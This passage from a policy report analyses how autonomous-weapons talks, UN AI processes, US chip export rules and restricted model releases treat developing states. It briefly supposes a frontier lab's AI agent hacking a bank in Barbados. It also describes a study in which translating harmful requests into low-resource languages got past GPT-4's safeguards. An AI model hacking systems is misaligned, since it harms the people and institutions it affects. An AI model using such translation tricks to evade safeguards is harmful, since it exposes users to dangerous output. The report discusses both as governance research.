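|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | A right to civilian technology in the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties | None |
| Transfers | Nuclear and chemical exporters need assurances about how a buyer will use sensitive goods | No transfers of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures |
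| Help with carrying out the rules | Mine clearance, victim care, advice from the chemical weapons agency | None, apart from voluntary exchanges about legal reviews |
| Verification | International inspectors in the nuclear and chemical treaties | None; each state investigates its own incidents |
| Security assurances | UN Security Council promises of help after a nuclear attack | None |
| Permanent privileges | Five states may keep nuclear weapons | None |

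The transfer clause applies the same rules to suppliers and buyers. All states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring the unlawful kind of weapon, but they may trade in the rest. The clause does not mention armed groups, although another clause requires governments to prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. A state may keep a minimum number of unlawful weapons for training and to develop countermeasures. According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, this exception came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It is open to every country, but one without weapons laboratories could make little use of it.

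The draft treats members equally in verification because it subjects none of them to inspection. It asks each government to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents and does not require it to report them to other countries. This keeps the burden of joining low, but members cannot check whether their neighbours are complying. Inspections would be difficult in any case, because the same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an army could change the software after the inspectors had left.

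In other areas of arms control, the Non-Aligned Movement has for decades demanded inspectors and a promise that states with a weapon will never use it against states without it. It asked for neither on autonomous weapons in its 2022 paper. The absence of these terms from the draft is therefore only weak evidence that the leading states refused them, since the Movement may not have demanded them.

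### What the final text left out

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later, In den Bosch summarised it under five headings: a definition, the laws of war and related prohibitions, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The summary contains nothing about civilian use, technical help or security assurances. Türkiye's statement and India's request also suggest that the report does not protect civilian research, since neither government would otherwise have had much reason to raise it. In the automatic transcript, France's delegate refers to "verification measures", but this may be a translation of the French *contrôle*, which can mean either control or checking.

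Supporters of a treaty lost several terms in the last round. Brazil regretted that the report no longer required autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable, or their use to be traceable. It also regretted that the report fell short on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba added that the report had dropped references to ethics and to explaining a system's behaviour. Austria said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

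The language on human control also changed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States objected to combining judgement and control "in a single package", arguing that a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations. The final report treats them as separate concepts and explains how they relate, which the American delegate welcomed. Both versions fall far short of the Non-Aligned Movement's demand for direct human control at all times.

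The duty to review the legality of new autonomous weapons seems to have become firmer. In December the draft said that governments "should" carry out these reviews. By the last evening, Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those containing "must". Its delegate said for the record that each country would carry out the reviews according to its own existing obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that requires its members to review new weapons.

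A country that buys an autonomous weapon has a duty to judge whether its soldiers can use it lawfully, but this is harder without the test results, training data and source code, which the manufacturer has. Under the December draft, governments should also run realistic tests, train operators, and reduce bias in the system and excessive trust in its decisions. A small defence ministry would need outside experts for much of this work. The draft encourages governments to share their review practices, but allows them to withhold information for national security or commercial secrecy.

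A requirement to make weapons predictable and traceable would have given buyers better grounds to ask for this information. A clause obliging exporters to supply test results would also have helped, as would a small international office that advised states on reviews, much as the chemical weapons agency advises its members. These are access terms, but unlike a right to enrich uranium, they would not spread the dangerous capability. They would help a country refuse unlawful uses of a weapon it had already bought.

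Smaller states also had limited means to put such ideas forward. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists numbered working papers from only two governments, Egypt and Türkiye, for the experts' 2026 sessions, although others proposed wording in the meetings. A sponsorship programme helped ten delegates attend the final session (United Nations), but the CCW has 128 parties. The Philippines said at the September meeting that autonomous weapons concern everyone and that the great military powers should not dominate the discussion.

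### Why access counts for less than in the nuclear treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five countries a permanent privilege, and its promises of technology and disarmament were partly compensation to the others. Nobody has proposed a similar division for autonomous weapons. Countries that refused to join an autonomous weapons treaty would remain free to have the weapons, but the treaty would not give them a special status. Smaller states would therefore lack one of the main reasons to demand something in return for joining.

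Drone technology is also much easier to obtain than nuclear technology. Only a handful of exporters could supply a nuclear power station, but anyone can now buy a small drone for a few hundred dollars and download free autopilot software. Farmers and delivery companies use similar equipment, but the draft restricts weapons. A government that expects to keep its civilian drones whatever it signs has little reason to bargain for them.

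Supporters of a treaty expect to benefit mainly from its restrictions. A country that fears a neighbour's drones gains if the neighbour has to keep humans in control, but not from a promise of drones for itself. Similarly, the main critics of export controls joined the chemical weapons treaty with their complaints unresolved.

However, the drafts are a poor record of what governments want, because In den Bosch built them from wording that nobody blocked. A government could have asked for help and had its request left out. Demands for access may also come later. Mexico did not propose the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's duty to share technology until two years after the first drafts, when states without the bomb could see what they were about to give up. The talks on autonomous weapons reach a similar stage in 2027 and 2028, when the experts are due to write an instrument. If supporters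 of a treaty then ask for a civilian-use clause or a fund, or refuse to sign without one, access will have mattered more than it now appears.

The same would be true if exporters started using the treaty to justify refusing sales. A common control list like those of the nuclear and chemical supplier groups could include cameras, navigation software and the chips that run image recognition, all of which have civilian uses. The experts' broad definition, which may cover any component that could help a weapon find its target, would make such a list easier to defend.

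## What do developing and non-aligned states ask of AI governance?

In the talks on autonomous weapons, most smaller states asked for limits and said little about sharing the technology. In discussions of AI as a whole, they usually put access first. Few poor countries expect autonomous weapons to make them richer, but nearly all hope AI will help their hospitals, schools and farms, and they worry that rules written for the most dangerous systems will restrict these uses too.

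### A right borrowed from the nuclear treaty

The Non-Aligned Movement devoted one paragraph to AI in its October 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The paragraph is nominally about military AI, but about half of it concerns civilian use. The Movement insists that no measure should undermine the "inalienable right of Member States to harness the benefits of AI systems". The phrase "inalienable right" comes from the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology, and the Movement uses it four times about nuclear energy in the same statement.

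| | NPT, Article IV | Non-Aligned Movement on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The right | To research, produce and use nuclear energy | To harness the benefits of AI |
| Purpose | Peaceful | Peaceful, and for sustainable development |
| Protection | Nothing in the treaty affects the right | No measure should undermine the right |
| What others should share | Equipment, materials, information | Technology, equipment, knowledge, technical help |
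| Condition | Compliance with the treaty's ban on weapons | None attached to the right itself |

Unlike the nuclear right, which covers making the technology, the AI right covers only its benefits. A government could get those benefits through a foreign company's chatbot without owning a chip, so the leading states could honor the AI right as worded more easily and with less danger. But the Non-Aligned Movement also asks for equipment and technology, and a country that received enough of both could train its own models.

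The Non-Aligned Movement claims a right to AI for every UN member, whether or not that state has accepted any limits. This is natural while there is no AI treaty to comply with, but it means the leading states get no restraint in return for what they share. The Movement also warns against using nuclear safety as a pretext for restricting exports. It makes no similar complaint about AI chips in this statement, although the United States had already controlled chip exports for several years.

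### How the demand entered UN texts

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024 without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Governments agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI through measures such as testing systems before release and managing their risks afterwards. They linked this work to development and called for closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

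China put forward its own resolution that July, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It dealt almost entirely with capacity-building, the UN's term for developing the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use a technology. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which is as close as a consensus text could come to criticising American export controls. Neither resolution covers military AI or obliges any government to provide anything.

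In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on technology. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. They also asked the UN secretary-general to report on voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building, including a global fund.

Costa Rica and Spain then led almost a year of talks on how the two bodies would work. The Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025, and Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, thanked the two countries for their work in a "complex and evolving negotiation process" (Group of 77 (2025)). The panel has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. It summarises research on AI's risks and opportunities but may not tell governments what to do.

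The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it opposed the panel's membership, saying that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and several close American allies voted in favour. By then the United States objected to UN involvement in general, so a more modest panel would probably not have won its support.

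### What they ask for

Participants at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November 2026, proposed that governments, companies and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Pooling makes sense for small countries, which might struggle to power a national data centre and leave it idle much of the time. But the countries sharing a pool would need to decide where to put the chips and who gets to use them first.

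**Data and skills.** When the leaders of the BRICS group (which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they asked for protection against the unauthorised use of data to train AI, and for fair payment to the data's owners. Here developing countries are suppliers, somewhat like Indonesia with its flu viruses, though AI developers can usually find other text to train on. African governments put more weight on training people. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which ministers endorsed in 2024, focuses on five areas: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, attracting investment and co-operating.

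One request is for open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own hardware. The General Assembly made open-source software, open data and open models one of the Global Dialogue's subjects. For a government with little money, a free model that no foreign company can withdraw is an attractive solution to the whole problem of access. Of these states' requests, it is also the hardest to reconcile with a safety regime, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after release, and users can remove its safeguards.

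At India's AI summit in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion for a global fund. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 96,000 H100 chips, or roughly 0.6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An even split would give each of the G77's 134 members about 720 chips, with no money left for buildings, electricity or staff. That would be enough to run and adapt good models, but far too few to train a frontier model. It would still exceed the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so each country would have to keep its chips at a monitored site.

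African governments called for a much larger sum in Kigali in April 2025, proposing a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with money from public, private and charitable sources. Guterres's fund was still a proposal in late November 2026, more than two years after governments first asked for options.

Developing and non-aligned states ask for seats in AI governance talks. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD. Only seven countries took part in all of them. Guterres has said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That can't be strictly true, since any UN member could take part in the debates of 2024 and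 2025, but the number is close to the advisory body's 118, which suggests roughly how many governments are new to these talks.

### New Delhi and Geneva

India's summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first in a developing country. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that tens of thousands of people attended, including the heads of leading technology companies. Britain's summit had focused on the dangers of frontier models, while the New Delhi agenda ranged from drug discovery and translation to jobs, online abuse and data centres' electricity use.

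Almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's final declaration, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris. In the New Delhi declaration, governments describe secure and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits", which makes safety a means to development. They also noted a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, but it is voluntary. As analysts had predicted before the summit, the promises were vague. The declaration required so little of the United States that its signature is weak evidence of a change of policy. At the same summit, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

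The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, was meant for discussing co-operation, sharing lessons and holding "open, transparent and inclusive discussions", according to the agenda in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Delegates could not negotiate there, so they made no binding decisions. The second day included a session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*). Guterres also announced a pledge on children's safety and called for independent testing before AI systems reach children, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*.

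Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the safety discussion, argued in September 2026 that the means to address AI's risks already exist and that governments should now act (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs will then consult governments on a common view of priorities for AI governance, so the process could yield an agreed text in 2027 at the earliest.

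### Safety and development in the same texts

| Text | Access and development | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | Narrow the gap between countries | Testing, safeguards, risk management |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | Nearly the whole text | A general aim |
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | Four of five areas of focus | One of five |
| Non-Aligned Movement, October 2025 | A right to benefits, technology transfer | Compliance with international law |
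| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Main theme | A basis for trust and growth |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared test methods and results | Nearly the whole text |

The table may overstate how much developing countries focus on development, because its documents come from forums with different purposes, and a capacity-building resolution will naturally focus on capacity. Some of the most interested governments refuse to choose between development and safety. At Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that cannot understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people (谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report from Xinhua's Chinese service).

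World Bank figures support Mottley. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, cited them before the summit, saying that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Many governments also cannot test a foreign model before their hospitals or banks start using it, so for them a testing laboratory is both a development project and a safety measure.

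Language provides a second link. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, of Brown University, translated 520 harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4, and translated the answers back. In English, fewer than 1% of the requests got past the model's safeguards. When the researchers could try several little-used languages for each request, 79% did. GPT-4 is an old model, but the UN's scientific panel said in a brief on 22 November 2026 that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean (allAfrica). Anyone with a translation program can exploit this weakness, including against people in rich countries, so it is partly in the leading states' own interest to pay for testing in languages such as Zulu.

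Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, of the ILINA Program in Nairobi, argued in 2023 that developing countries could have real influence over the global governance of catastrophic AI risks. They objected to the assumption, common among safety researchers, that only the United States, China and Europe matter, and pointed to India and Singapore in particular. Kenya has since become the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members test models together.

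These arguments link access to one kind of safety, protection from AI systems that arrive from abroad. They give weaker support to limits on developing frontier models, because a government can want its own testers, cheaper chips and better models in its own language without having a view on a cap on training runs. Mottley said some participants at Bridgetown went further and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. By then, 32 states and the European Commission had also signed a call from Norway and Finland for control of such models (Global Issues).

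The summit was more cautious about Mottley's practical demands. When asked, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She said the switch must be "a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a seller might decline those terms. It would be harder to turn away the Caribbean as a whole or a group of African buyers.

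### What leaders and publics say they want

Officials' views are mostly recorded in speeches. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, against three in 2017 (Global Issues). The subject spread quickly, but leaders can mention it in a speech without giving anything up, so speeches are weak evidence of what a government would trade. Reaching Critical Will keeps an index of what each country said the year before, and many entries are as general as that of Haiti's leader, who wanted AI to serve peace.

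The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and 70% of all respondents thought it needed regulation. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that few people in poorer countries knew much about AI. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about it.

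Pew also asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI well. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. In India, 89% trusted their own government. These results fit governments' demand to set their own rules, and suggest that neither the United States nor China has broad public trust to regulate AI.

Online survey samples in poorer countries lean towards young, urban and educated people, who have the most to gain from AI. Neither survey covered whether people would accept limits on their country's AI in return for access or protection, which is the choice a treaty would present. A public that is optimistic about AI and wants it regulated could accept or reject that deal.

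### Offers from Beijing and Washington

China presents itself as a partner to developing countries. In September 2024 it published an action plan on AI capacity-building and promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. It also set up a group of friends at the UN with Zambia. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese diplomats contrast this with American policy. The disarmament ambassador Shen Jian complained to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that a "certain country" was using cybersecurity to suppress others (Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*).

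In September 2024, the Biden administration announced a partnership with technology companies to spend more than $100 million on AI access and skills in developing countries. President Donald Trump replaced that approach with a focus on exports. In July 2025, he ordered officials to promote complete American packages of chips, models, security and applications, with help from government lenders. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios added a plan to send technically trained volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps.

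| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main offer | Free open-weight models, training courses | Full packages of American technology, with loans |
| View of the UN | Supports a central role | Rejects global governance |
| Main risk for the buyer | Dependence on Chinese suppliers, political influence | Dependence on suppliers subject to American export rules |

Developing countries have gained access to AI mostly through companies. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released strong models that anyone can download, which has probably done more for access than the training courses. Microsoft, which competes with them, estimated that DeepSeek's share of use in Africa was two to four times as high as elsewhere in 2025. American companies supply most of the cloud computing and the best-known chatbots, and the largest American-backed data centres planned in the developing world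 are in the Gulf, whose governments can pay. Microsoft also estimated that 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South.

Neither the Chinese plan nor the American order promised any country a specific amount of compute. In terms of the joining condition, both governments offer some benefit (B) without asking for restraint (C). This suits the recipients, but it also lets smaller states get much of what they want without joining any safety agreement. Competition between the two suppliers raises the value of staying out (O), as competition among nuclear exporters did in the 1970s.

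### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government (allAfrica).

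The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Of the nine governments on the Dutch list, only Bahrain and Sierra Leone belong to the G77. Sierra Leone was also one of the five African signatories of the 2025 paper on autonomous weapons, so its support is probably deliberate.

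The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, a public repository of test methods, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways to shut down their models and to support outside testing "where appropriate". The version on the French president's website, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), calls for urgent results on verification, a word missing from the Canadian version.

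Parts of the text are useful to developing countries. Governments said they would clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when harm crosses borders, as in Mottley's example of the bank. They also want test results to be more accessible to countries in all regions. But the signatories promised no money, chips or technology to support their opening hope that advanced AI will be "widely available to all." Macron has since argued that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of market access, which would give the Call some force if the European Union adopted the idea. A poor country could set the same condition, but it would have a much smaller market to withhold.

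### Guterres's one-year framework

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, more than 250 delegates attended the summit in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply them (allAfrica). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that agreement on safety measures and testing could be a starting point.

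Guterres repeated the proposal at the Security Council the next day, said that companies must be accountable as well as governments, and described the Dialogue and the scientific panel as the means of achieving this (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). This would give smaller states a better position than in Paris, where France and a small group of mostly rich governments settled the text. Every country can attend the Dialogue, and a government that missed the earlier meetings would not have to sign a text that others had already finished.

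Before the summit, Gill described the proposal in more modest terms. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said, but a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions (Global Issues). Countries could join easily, which makes wide support likely. But the proposal leaves open how independent oversight would work, since a voluntary framework gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory in California or Shenzhen. The summit produced a Call to Action for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but no negotiated text. The Finnish transport ministry drew much the same message from the summit, that countries should share AI's benefits more evenly (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

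Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the next secretary-general will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and Chinese experts were expected, but neither government has agreed to negotiate.

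## How do present controls on chips and models treat smaller states?

No treaty limits who may develop advanced AI, but smaller states already face restrictions that others set. The United States decides who may buy the most advanced chips, and a few American developers decide who may use their most capable models. A government would judge an offer to join a more formal regime against these arrangements.

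### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls chips by their total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the main control starts. The control also covers chips that American companies design but manufacture abroad, according to the summary of Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Shipping these Nvidia chips from Taiwan to Brazil therefore requires American permission.

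Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The first controls, in October 2022, were aimed at China. A year later BIS extended them to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo and to Macau, with a presumption that it would refuse licences, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The embargoed countries include Iran and Russia, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, which are not suspected of training frontier models. Sales to much of the Middle East and Central Asia also needed licences, but these were more likely to be granted. Most other developing countries could buy freely.

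### Three tiers and a cap

In its last week in office, the Biden administration replaced this list with a system for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put countries into three tiers:

- **Allies.** Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries almost without limit. No country of the Global South was among the 18.
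- **The middle.** About 120 countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, Israel and Poland, could each import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double this.
- **Embargoed countries.** The presumption of refusal remained.

Customers in the middle tier could also buy chips outside their country's allocation. A customer could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 over two years. Even so, the basic allocation was only about 0.3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

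American cloud companies could build in middle-tier countries under a separate approval, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The tiers therefore limited how much compute a country could host as well as how much it could own.

Supporters argued on security grounds that frontier training needs very large clusters, so a cap on chips could keep those clusters in friendly countries while leaving plenty of chips for hospitals and universities. Critics objected that a country's cap depended on its relationship with Washington and not on anything it had done. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same tier as Kenya.

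The caps never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Some smaller states escaped an unequal rule partly because Nvidia and richer countries also opposed it. The legal status of parts of the rule was unclear for the next 18 months.

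Washington made deals with governments that could pay rather than setting general rules. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for a state-backed company in the United Arab Emirates and the same number for one in Saudi Arabia.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The rule formally abolishes the tiers and makes two changes that matter to developing countries.

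One control covers data centres anywhere in the world. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid this limit by splitting the work among data centres that they run as one system. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

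The other change singles out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to these five countries unless the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. The commerce secretary can add other countries.

At the end of 2026, a company in Kenya, India or Peru can usually buy advanced chips without a licence, provided it does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. A company in Malaysia or Brazil needs permission, as do buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for China, the main target of the controls, by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review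 for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200.

### Brazil's position

| Period | Terms for a Brazilian company buying H100-class chips |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to May 2025 | No licence |
| January 2025 rule, never enforced | Middle tier: about 50,000 for the whole country through 2027, plus small orders and approved companies |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | No licence in practice |
| Since 19 November 2026 | A licence, unless the buyer is American-owned |

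Brazil's science ministry plans a supercomputer costing about R$1 billion, or about $200 million. If it spent all of that on H100s at 2025 prices, it could buy about 6,000, or 12% of the allocation under the January 2025 rule. BIS would probably have approved the purchase, because that rule presumed approval until a country reached its cap. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the government could now choose a supplier, have the money ready and still have to wait for an American licence. The old rule limited Brazil more on paper, but it set a known cap that the country could plan around.

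The exemption for American-owned companies may annoy Brazilians more than the licence requirement itself. Queiroz notes that a Brazilian company may need permission to build a data centre when an American multinational building a similar one nearby does not.

BIS also offered no public evidence against Brazil. According to Queiroz, the rule names no Brazilian company and describes no diversion in the country. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why Brazil is on a list with four Southeast Asian hubs, and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará. Souza's opinion column, *Data center no Brasil*, also points to Ceará, where TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, has a data centre project. This is plausible, because the restriction on remote access exempts recommendation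 systems, TikTok's main use of AI, and Washington might have wanted a second means of control. But if ByteDance is the reason, the rule burdens every Brazilian buyer because of one foreign company's project.

The security case is much stronger for Southeast Asia, through which smugglers have moved restricted chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress want to know whether officials mishandled a diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia. BIS argues that rented chips can train models for weapons development and cyber-espionage just as imported chips can. If so, a ban on shipping chips to China achieves little while Chinese companies can use the same chips over the internet. The argument seems right, but it supports the worldwide rule on renting much better than it supports an extra licence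 for a Brazilian university.

Washington wrote the rule in a way that gave foreign governments little chance to argue this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Foreign governments can send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system.

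Brazil was already spreading its risk. In August 2026 its government was planning to buy two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília. In early December, da Costa (2026) reported in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* that Serpro, the federal data-processing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating its installation in government systems. The August plan came before the American rule, so the rule cannot have caused Brazil's interest in Chinese hardware, but it gives Brazil another reason to continue. Buying from Chinese suppliers also carries legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips might break American export law.

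### Who gets restricted models

The January 2025 rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The November 2026 rule removes that control, so it is mostly up to developers which foreigners may use a model.

Developers limit access to their models in several ways. A developer may keep a model inside the company, or let a government institute test it before release. It may offer a public version that refuses dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and a more permissive version to security professionals who prove their identity. Some developers also exclude whole countries. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. This ownership test is much like the headquarters test in the chip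 rules.

The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that this model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic discussed the model with American officials, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it.

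All the launch partners were American. Anthropic did not publish a full list of the other participants, so some may have been in the Global South, but no government or company there was publicly known to be taking part when the project began.

The choice of partners is easy to defend. Banks in Lagos also use Windows, Linux and Chrome, and a fix to any of them protects every customer who installs it. Giving more organizations access would have increased the chance of a leak. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

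The people left out have two good objections. First, the named partners maintain the software that everyone shares, but none of them runs Kenya's M-Pesa, India's UPI or Brazil's Pix, the payment systems on which those economies depend. Second, patches protect only those who install them. Once a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, which leaves anyone slow to update less safe than before. Low-income countries have very few computer emergency response teams and will be among the slowest. Early access for a few national teams, or help with installing patches, would address much of this complaint without giving the model to many more people.

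### What downloadable models change

Open-weight models are the main way around these restrictions. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the strongest ones, which trail the best closed models by some months. Mistral AI in Europe and several American companies have also released open-weight models. OpenAI published two in August 2025, and the larger one can run on a single H100 chip. A ministry that downloads such a model can adapt it to local languages and keep its data in the country.

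Open models that trail restricted ones help most with ordinary uses such as translation, teaching and office work, where a model a few months old is nearly as good as the newest. They help much less against new attacks. If a restricted model can find flaws in a country's banking software today, an open model that can do the same next year will reach that country's defenders and attackers at the same time.

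Countries that use open models still need chips to run them. One H100 can serve a small office, but a national health service would need hundreds or thousands of chips, and shipping them to Brazil or Indonesia now requires an American licence. Running Chinese models on Chinese chips would avoid the licence requirement but make these countries dependent on Beijing.

The supply of free models is not guaranteed either. Meta once offered the best-known downloadable models, the Llama series, but kept its Muse Spark model closed in 2026. Chinese companies could do the same once they no longer need free releases to win customers, or Beijing could order them to. Users can keep the open models they have already downloaded, but access to new ones depends on developers continuing to release them.

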